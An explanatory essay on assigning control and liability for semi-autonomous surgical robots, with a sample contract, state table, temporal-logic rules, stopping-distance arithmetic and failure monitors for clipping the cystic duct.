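Suppose a robot that stitches bowel drives its needle into a blood vessel, and the patient's lawyer, the hospital and the manufacturer all want to know who was in control. A video shows the needle but not whose command moved it. From a log of every holder, transition, approval and veto, they could establish that the robot held the instrument, that the surgeon had approved this stitch 40 seconds earlier, and that the tissue had moved 4 mm since then. If the contract cancels approvals after 3 mm of movement, the stitch violated it. With a teleoperated robot, Intuitive could argue that the surgeon was responsible unless the equipment failed. Here the log would show that the equipment failed by acting on a cancelled approval, even though no part was broken.

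A log can equally mislead. Suppose this time the robot kept to its contract, and the entries for the last seconds read as follows:

- 0.0 s: the display warns that the robot has lost track of the tissue;
- 1.2 s: the needle enters the vessel;
- 1.5 s: the surgeon presses the veto;
- 1.6 s: the arm stops.

Read quickly, this shows a supervising surgeon who reacted too late. But the arm takes 0.1 seconds to stop, so the surgeon could have prevented the injury only by pressing the button within

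*1.2 s − 0.1 s = 1.1 s*

of the warning. The distracted drivers in the simulator experiment needed about 2.7 seconds, though a surgeon who was already watching should be faster. If trials showed that most surgeons need two seconds, the log would prove that this one had no realistic chance. It would also point to a design fault, since the robot kept moving after it lost the tissue.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame in such cases a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. A contract may make it easier to blame the surgeon, because it states in writing that the surgeon supervises the robot and can stop it. A manufacturer could then point to the veto button in its defense, even if no one could have stopped the robot in time.

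In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the recorded data documented the software's failure as thoroughly as the safety driver's. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact without recognising her as a pedestrian. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down at a phone. The Board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

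Leaving out the log would not protect surgeons, because without one the manufacturer's engineers are often the only people who can reconstruct what happened. It is better to decide beforehand when supervision counts as control. A contract could state that the surgeon answers for failing to veto an action only if:

1. the display showed a sign of the danger;
2. the time left, after subtracting the robot's stopping time, was longer than the response time measured in trials;
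3. the surgeon had no other task that the contract allowed or required at that moment.

In all other cases, the failure to stop the robot would not count against the surgeon. These conditions can't bind a court, and a surgeon might still be at fault for choosing an unsuitable patient. But an expert witness could test whether the conditions were met, and the manufacturer would have a reason to design warnings that come early enough. The conditions also follow the principle of Ficuciello and colleagues that blame should depend on whether surgeons fulfilled the duties of control, which presupposes that they were able to fulfill them.

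Even a complete log records only that a warning appeared and that a surgeon approved a plan, not whether anyone saw the warning or how carefully the surgeon checked the plan. The robot's computer and the display also need a common clock, because a difference of half a second could reverse the order of the entries in the example. The hospital should have its own copy of the log so that the manufacturer doesn't hold the only one.

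The AI Act requires providers and hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but patients often sue later than that. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives manufacturers another reason to keep the logs. Courts may order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so.

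### What patients expect to be told

Under these rules, patients have a say in how surgeon and robot divide the work only through consent to the operation. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of these, 56% said they would be quite or extremely willing to have a semi-autonomous robot take part in an operation. A little under half were highly willing to let it control the instruments, but only 14% were willing to leave it decisions that could cause a disability.

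The interviewers also asked what patients would need to know before consenting.

| Information | Patients who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the surgeon will use the robot | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| The category of control the robot will have | 78% |
| Whether the robot trains on the patient's data | 76% |
| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
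| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |

A contract already contains the answers to several of these questions, but in a form few patients could use. A surgeon might explain a stitching robot's contract like this: "The robot will sew about 20 stitches. I approve each one before the needle moves, and I can stop it at any time. In tests on pigs, a person had to correct about one stitch in three." This explanation covers the robot's role, the division of control and the robot's record, and a patient would learn more from it than from being told that the robot operates at level 2.

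All 50 patients expected their surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot worked. That would rule out a fully remote operation unless the patient had specifically agreed to one, and it would mean telling the patient beforehand about a handover to another surgeon. Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose involvement they would also expect the surgeon to disclose. Several also worried that surgeons who rely on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation by hand.

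The figures are a rough guide. The researchers contacted 572 patients to find 50 participants, all from one medical centre and most of them comfortable with computers. The interviewers began by describing several benefits of the robots, which may have raised the share who were willing. Participants were also judging a robot they had never encountered, so a patient about to have an operation might ask for less detail, or much more.

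## A sample contract for clipping and cutting the cystic duct

A contract for one autonomous task can fit on a few pages. The sample below covers clipping and cutting the cystic duct, the tube that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. It combines features of existing robots, experiments and published proposals. Its numbers are examples, not clinical limits, and nobody has tested it on a robot.

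This contract covers only the duct portion of the task that Kim and colleagues automated on pig organs with SRT-H. The robot places three clips on the cystic duct, then cuts between them. The worst failure is clipping and cutting the wrong tube. In *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder*, Rauf, Echevarria and colleagues (2026) report that bile duct injuries occur in 0.4 to 1.5% of gallbladder removals.

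Surgeons already guard against this error with the *critical view of safety*. They clear the fat and fibrous tissue from around the duct and artery, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder. SAGES's *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries* advises surgeons to consider a momentary pause to check this view before they clip or cut any duct. The evidence for the pause is thin, and Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* recommends it only as a best practice based on expert opinion. But the pause takes a few seconds, and it comes exactly where a robot would need approval.

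### The clauses

In the contract, the *planner* is the software that proposes and carries out movements. The *safety controller* is a small separate computer that can stop the arms and hold them still but cannot start a task. The *tool arm* carries the clip applier or the scissors, and another arm holds the gallbladder with a grasper.

1. *People.* The console surgeon commands the robot. A bedside surgeon, scrubbed and able to finish by open surgery, takes command if the console surgeon cannot continue, and may act on the patient immediately in heavy bleeding. An assistant loads clips and applies suction. The log names all three.
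2. *Task and operating domain.* The robot places three clips on the cystic duct and cuts it once, in an adult having a planned operation. The duct is no more than 4 mm wide, and at least 10 mm of it is exposed. Severe inflammation or a second duct puts the patient outside the domain.
3. *Conditions before start.* The console surgeon and the bedside surgeon have each confirmed the critical view. The camera is still, the software is tracking the duct, every veto button has passed a test that day, and the log is running.
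4. *Authority.* Under surgeon control, the console surgeon holds every arm. During autonomous motion, the planner holds the tool arm and the safety controller keeps the other arms still. At all other times, the safety controller holds every arm. The electric cutting current stays disconnected.
5. *Approval and expiry.* Each approval covers one movement. An *approach* brings the open jaws to the duct. A *closure* shuts them over at least three seconds, reopens them and withdraws the tool. Before an approach, the surgeon marks the intended position on the screen, and only then does the planner show its own. If the two are more than 2 mm apart, the planner may not proceed. An approval lapses after 20 seconds, or immediately if the duct moves more than 1 mm from its expected position, a start condition fails or someone vetoes.
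6. *Handover.* The console surgeon may take the arms back at any time, after stopping any autonomous motion. The arms stay still until the hand controllers match the instruments. The software may ask for a handover but cannot complete one without the surgeon.
7. *Veto.* The console surgeon, the bedside surgeon and the assistant each have a latching veto button. A veto cancels the approval, and nobody has to give a reason first. Lifting a foot from the hold-to-run pedal only pauses the robot. A separate button cuts the power to an arm that does not respond.
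8. *Safe states.* In free space, the tool arm holds its position. With the jaws around the duct, they keep their present opening while the arm yields to small forces, so that breathing does not tear the duct. An arm that the surgeon has marked as controlling bleeding keeps its grip.
9. *Return to autonomy after a veto.* The team resets the button, both surgeons confirm the critical view again on a new image, and the console surgeon approves a new plan. After two vetoes of the same clip or cut, the surgeon finishes the task by hand.
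10. *Log.* For every transition, the log records the time, the holder of each arm, the result of each guard, the software versions, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. It also stores the image of the critical view, what the display showed, the jaw opening, and the delay between each veto and the stop.
11. *Software.* The robot loads the contract and the approved software before the operation and can change neither. A change to the planner, the sensors, their software or the arms requires new tests.

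The contract limits the duct's width because a wide duct may be the wrong one. Rauf and colleagues give the usual cystic duct as 2 to 3 mm wide and 2 to 4 cm long. Stones can stretch it to 5 mm, making it resemble the common bile duct. A 4 mm limit would exclude some patients with normal anatomy, but they would lose only the robot's help with one step.

Some evidence also supports asking two surgeons to confirm the view. According to Rauf and colleagues, consulting a colleague during a difficult operation may prevent nearly one misidentification in five. The bedside surgeon should answer before hearing the console surgeon's opinion, which is meant to make deferring to it less likely. Similarly, the console surgeon marks the clip before seeing the robot's choice, which is meant to reduce automation bias.

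The assistant's role follows Marano and colleagues, whose bedside assistant keeps suction, instrument exchange, a stop and emergency access while one surgeon at the console coordinates everything else. In this contract, the assistant loads clips while the arms are locked, so the arm's holder doesn't change.

Most of the log's fields come from Zabolotnii, whose record also distinguishes a rejected review from one that timed out. This matters after an injury because a rejection shows that the surgeon judged the plan, whereas a surgeon who let the review time out may never have looked at it. Surgeons already document the critical view with still images or video, so storing the picture adds little work.

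The ban on self-modification resembles one in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026). There, clinicians write the rules, a computer outside the robot translates them into logic, and the robot receives them at the start of a session. The robot can evaluate the rules but cannot write or alter them.

### Five states and the transitions between them

The table presents the clauses as a state machine. In *Plan proposed*, the arms are locked while the surgeon considers a movement. *Safe hold* is whichever safe state in clause 8 fits the tool's situation.

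| Transition | Who may start it | Guard | Time limit | Result on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon control → plan proposed | Console surgeon | Start conditions hold; arms at rest | Plan on screen within 10 s | Surgeon keeps control |
| Plan proposed → autonomous motion | Console surgeon, by approving the movement and holding the pedal down | Approval valid; start conditions still hold; for an approach, clearance exceeds stopping distance | Pedal down within 5 s of approval | Approval lapses; arms stay locked |
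| Autonomous motion → plan proposed | Planner | Movement complete; arm at rest | 20 s after approval | Safe hold |
| Any state except surgeon control → safe hold | Anyone with a veto button; console surgeon, by releasing the pedal; safety controller | None | 0.15 s | Alarm; team uses the power-off button |
| Safe hold → autonomous motion | Console surgeon, by pressing the pedal again | Only a pedal release caused the stop; approval still valid; start conditions hold | Within 2 s of the release | Safe hold continues; a new approval is necessary |
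| Safe hold → plan proposed | Console surgeon | Veto button reset; start conditions confirmed on a new image | Plan on screen within 10 s | Safe hold continues |
| Plan proposed or safe hold → handover | Console surgeon | Surgeon's head in the viewer | 0.5 s | Arms stay locked; alarm calls the bedside surgeon |
| Handover → surgeon control | Safety controller | Hand controllers match position, angle and grip | 3 s | Safe hold; alarm calls the bedside surgeon |

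For one clip, the surgeon asks for a plan, marks the position, approves the approach and holds the pedal down. The robot brings the open jaws to the duct and stops, which returns it to the *plan proposed* state. The surgeon can then see whether the jaws enclose only the duct, and approves the closure separately. Three clips and a cut therefore need eight approvals, which take 40 seconds at five seconds each.

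The transition into *safe hold* has no guard, because any condition on stopping could prevent a stop. Every transition towards autonomous motion needs the console surgeon. The safety controller completes a handover only after the surgeon has asked for it, so the robot cannot hand over to somebody who isn't ready.

### Three rules in temporal logic

Some requirements must hold across the whole table. Engineers can write them in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about measurements that change over time. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023) uses the symbol □ for "always" and ◇ for "at some point from now on". *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) writes these operators as G and F, each with a time interval. An arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side".

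The *one-holder rule* is that each arm always has exactly one holder. For any arm, let *S*, *P* and *C* be 1 if the surgeon, the planner or the safety controller holds it, and 0 otherwise. Then, for every arm,

*□ (S + P + C = 1).*

A sum of 0 is as much a fault as a sum of 2, because an arm that nobody controls may sag or let go of the gallbladder.

The *approval rule* is that autonomous motion requires a valid approval:

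*□ (auto → valid).*

Here *auto* means that the contract's state is "autonomous motion", whether or not the arm is physically moving. No real robot could satisfy a rule about physical movement, because an arm takes a moment to stop after its approval lapses. The 2013 proof of the no-go boundary had to account for the same kind of delay.

The *veto rule* is that the robot reaches the safe state within a time *T* after a veto:

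*□ (veto → ◇[0, T] hold).*

*Veto* is true when someone presses a veto button outside surgeon control. *Hold* is true when the tool arm has stopped driving the tool and the jaws are in the safe state that clause 8 prescribes. In the sample contract, *T* is 0.15 seconds.

On its own, the veto rule would let a robot stop for an instant and then carry on, because the formula requires only one moment of holding. The approval rule prevents this because a veto cancels the approval, and the robot needs a new one to return to autonomous motion.

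### How far the tip travels before it stops

Suppose the tool is heading for the common bile duct at 5 mm a second. The surgeon needs 0.70 seconds to notice and press the button, the signal takes 0.10 seconds to reach the arm, and the arm brakes in 0.05 seconds. The tip travels

*5 mm/s × (0.70 + 0.10 + 0.05) s = 4.25 mm.*

If the clearance is 3 mm, the tool reaches the bile duct before it stops. At 3 mm a second, it travels 2.55 mm and stops in time.

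| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 5 mm/s | Distance at 3 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's reaction | 0.70 s | 3.50 mm | 2.10 mm |
| Signal | 0.10 s | 0.50 mm | 0.30 mm |
| Braking | 0.05 s | 0.25 mm | 0.15 mm |
| Total | 0.85 s | 4.25 mm | 2.55 mm |
| Remaining from 3 mm of clearance | | −1.25 mm | 0.45 mm |

The calculation slightly overestimates the distance, because it treats the arm as moving at full speed until the end of braking. With steady braking, the faster tool would travel about 4.1 mm, which is still too far.

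The contract has to separate the human delay from the machine delay because the manufacturer controls only the second. *T* in the veto rule therefore starts when someone presses the button and covers only the last 0.15 seconds. Even with no signal delay and instant braking, the tool would travel 3.5 mm at 5 mm a second while the surgeon reacted, so a better machine would not be enough to make the faster setting acceptable. The remedies are to slow down, keep more clearance or stop without waiting for the surgeon.

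The assumed reaction time of 0.70 seconds is also the least certain number in the sum. At 3 mm a second and with 3 mm of clearance, the surgeon has at most 0.85 seconds to react. If the surgeon took 2.7 seconds, as the distracted drivers in the simulator did, the tip would travel 8.55 mm. A hospital should therefore measure reaction times in its own drills and use a slow result, such as the 95th percentile, because about half of the responses would take longer than the average.

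Errors in the measured clearance use up the margin too. If the camera can be wrong by 1 mm, only 2 mm of the 3 mm is certain, and the speed limit falls to

*2 mm ÷ 0.85 s ≈ 2.4 mm/s.*

Such speeds add little time if they apply only near the duct. The last 30 mm of an approach takes 10 seconds at 3 mm a second and 6 seconds at 5 mm a second, so four approaches would take 16 seconds longer at the slower speed.

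### Bleeding hides the duct

The first scenario for testing the table is a bleed during the approach for the second clip. Blood covers the duct while the tool is still 12 mm away.

1. The software loses the duct, so a start condition fails and the approval lapses. The safety controller takes the tool arm and moves the robot into *safe hold*.
2. The planner cannot offer a new plan, because the guard on *plan proposed* requires a visible duct. The surgeon's way forward is *handover*.
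3. The assistant starts suction immediately, which needs no change of holder.
4. The console surgeon takes over once the hand controllers match the instruments. If they don't match within three seconds, the arms return to *safe hold* and the alarm calls the bedside surgeon.

Blocking the planner here is consistent with surgical practice. *Importance of cystic pedicle dissection in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* forbids blind clipping before the surgeon has identified the source of the bleeding and requires conversion to open surgery if the team can't control it.

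Three seconds is a long wait during a brisk bleed, and the table could shorten it for the grasper. The grasper has not moved since the surgeon gave it up, so if the console also kept the left hand controller locked, the two still match. The surgeon could then take the grasper back immediately while the tool arm is aligning. This would not break the one-holder rule, which applies to each arm separately.

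Converting to open surgery does not fully solve the problem either. Rauf and colleagues point out that it only changes how the surgeon reaches the site, and that younger surgeons have had less practice in open operations on the bile ducts. They cite studies in which more than 3% of converted patients had a bile duct injury. Part of that rate must be due to surgeons converting the hardest cases. Still, these findings are a good reason for clause 1 to require a bedside surgeon who can finish by open surgery, rather than any available doctor.

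Once the bleeding is under control, both surgeons have to confirm the critical view again before the planner proposes anything, because suction, pressure and new clips may have changed the anatomy.

### A veto with the clip half closed

In the second test, the surgeon has approved the closure, which takes three seconds. After 1.5 seconds of closing, the surgeon sees a second tube between the jaws and presses the veto. The jaws stop 0.15 seconds later, when they are 55% closed.

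If the surgeon vetoes the action while a clip is half closed, clause 8 keeps the jaws as they are and lets the arm yield as the patient breathes. Closing the clip fully would carry out the action the surgeon had just forbidden. Opening the jaws might let a plastic clip that had not yet locked spring off into the abdomen, or leave a metal clip, which bends permanently, hanging on the duct. A half-closed clip may bruise the duct if it stays there, so this state is safe only for seconds or minutes.

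The veto cancels the approval, and in the table *safe hold* is followed by *handover*. Matching the grip is the critical step, as when a da Vinci surgeon returns to the viewer with a needle in the jaws. The surgeon can then open the jaws slowly while the assistant holds a grasper ready to catch the clip, and inspect both tubes for damage. SRT-H would be a poor choice for this rescue because its demonstrators mostly used clips that did not lock.

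The veto is useful here because the jaws close slowly. If the second tube becomes visible just as the jaws begin to move, the surgeon and the machine together need 0.85 seconds to stop them. A clip that takes three seconds to close would be 28% closed by then, compared with 85% for one that takes one second.

A late veto can stop the scissors with the duct partly cut, but stopping is still the better rule. If it is the cystic duct, the clips on either side limit the leak and the surgeon can finish the cut. If it is the common bile duct, a partial cut is usually easier to repair than a complete one, which often requires surgeons to rebuild the liver's bile drainage.

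### Checking the rules by proof, monitoring and drill

The three rules need different kinds of evidence, and none of the methods is enough alone.

| Rule | Proof | Runtime monitor | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | No transition gives an arm two holders or none | Compares the source of each command with the recorded holder | Console surgeon requests an arm while the assistant is changing its tool |
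| Approval | Every route into autonomous motion requires a valid approval | Checks the approval's age and the duct's position in every cycle | Trainer moves an artificial duct after approval; robot must refuse to continue |
| Veto | No state except surgeon control ignores the veto; delays add up to less than *T* | Times each stop and raises an alarm if the arm is late | Team members press the button with a clip half closed |

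To prove the approval rule, an engineer first shows that both transitions into autonomous motion, from *plan proposed* and from *safe hold*, require a valid approval. The engineer must then show that every event that ends an approval also ends autonomous motion. The table is small enough for a computer to check every combination of state, approval and veto.

Such a check can catch mistakes that are easy to miss when reading the contract. Suppose the veto worked only while the robot was moving. The surgeon lifts a foot in alarm, and the robot pauses. Half a second later the assistant presses the veto, which has no effect because the arm is already still. The surgeon's foot drops back onto the pedal within two seconds, and the robot resumes the movement that the assistant tried to cancel. The sample table prevents this by applying the veto in *safe hold* as well.

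*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a proof of this kind for robots that work beside people. Its theorem is that, for every safety configuration and system state, the monitor selects an action that the safety policy allows. The result follows from how the monitor chooses actions and does not show that the policy itself is good.

Monitors check during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof hold. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes verification before a robot is deployed from monitoring during operation, which can halt the robot so that a user can intervene. Some monitors test explicit rules, such as a limit on the age of an approval. Others check for behaviour that resembles a known failure or departs from normal operation, and these are more useful when nobody can list every possible fault.

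Engineers have already built monitors of this second type for surgical robots. The monitor in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) first identifies the surgeon's current gesture from the robot's motion, then applies an error detector trained for that gesture. Typical errors vary by gesture, such as dropping the needle while passing it between instruments or leaving a knot loose while tightening the thread. The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for stitching. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) adds video and written descriptions of the errors, and improves on earlier F1 scores by up to 16.6% on one dataset.

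The closest example to the sample contract is a monitor for a robot that moves by itself. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on successful demonstrations. It uses a few recent images and the robot's commands to predict the camera image a moment later. The monitor scores how unlikely the actual image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they ran each task successfully 19 times and took the highest score from any of those runs. Another successful run under the same conditions then has at most a one-in-twenty chance of causing a false alarm.

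They tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two tasks on a da Vinci research robot. With a camera near the instrument's tip, it detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs. When simulated blood covered the image, it caught all 40 cases, in about 0.07 seconds. In the sample contract, that alarm plus the machine's 0.15 seconds would stop the tool within

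*3 mm/s × 0.22 s = 0.66 mm.*

Other failures took longer. The average delay was 0.98 seconds, which would let the tool travel about 3.4 mm, more than the 3 mm of clearance. On average, this monitor would be slower than the assumed surgeon, so it can support the surgeon's veto but not replace it.

It was also weaker on the errors that matter most for a clip. It detected 82% of failures involving a wrong position, and 88% of failures that arose naturally, compared with 99% of those the engineers induced. Detection fell to 46% with a fixed camera overlooking the scene, which is a serious problem for ordinary da Vinci instruments because they have no cameras at their tips. Huang and colleagues used synthetic tissue and demonstrations from a single operator. Their system does not recover from the failures it detects.

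False alarms would be more a nuisance than a danger. If each of the eight approved movements had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of operations would have at least one unnecessary stop (1 − 0.975⁸). A stop in free space takes a few seconds and requires a new approval, but a stop with a clip half closed requires a delicate rescue, even if the alarm was false. Engineers might therefore set a higher alarm threshold during closure and rely more on the surgeon, who has just inspected the jaws.

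An alarm must also trigger a response. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), an early study of a single task with a few non-expert operators, left open how to convey alerts safely and effectively to a surgical team. That question is less urgent in the sample contract because the robot has already stopped.

Drills can measure the surgeon's reaction time for the stopping-distance calculation and test whether the bedside surgeon takes over when the alarm sounds. Marano and colleagues cite a simulation of emergency robot removal in which 30 participants completed 12 cycles and improved their readiness, though it did not show a benefit to patients. A drill for this contract could use an artificial duct and red dye, with the simulated bleed starting at a different step each time.

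### What no rule can check

The robot could obey the contract and still cut the wrong duct. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that most major bile duct injuries begin with misidentification, as when a surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then clips and divides it. If both surgeons made that error, each arm would still have one holder, every approval would be valid and nobody would use the veto. The monitor might not detect the error either, because the movement would look like a normal clip.

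The contract can require tests that make the mistake less likely. In *cholangiography*, the surgeon injects a contrast agent into the duct and takes an X-ray of the bile ducts. Rauf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than two million patients in which routine use was associated with fewer bile duct injuries than selective use, although large database studies have given inconsistent results. A fluorescent dye can also make the ducts glow on the camera image, but the light penetrates only 5 to 10 mm of tissue. A guard can verify that the team took the image, but whether they read it correctly is still a matter of judgement.

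Software also can't establish how carefully the surgeons looked. Michael Brunt, a surgeon quoted by the American College of Surgeons, says that videos of operations with bile duct injuries look very similar, with the surgeon misreading the anatomy and never obtaining the critical view. He recommends a pause "before you burn your bridges". The robot can enforce the pause by keeping its jaws open, but a surgeon who is already certain may just wait for the button to become active without rechecking the anatomy.
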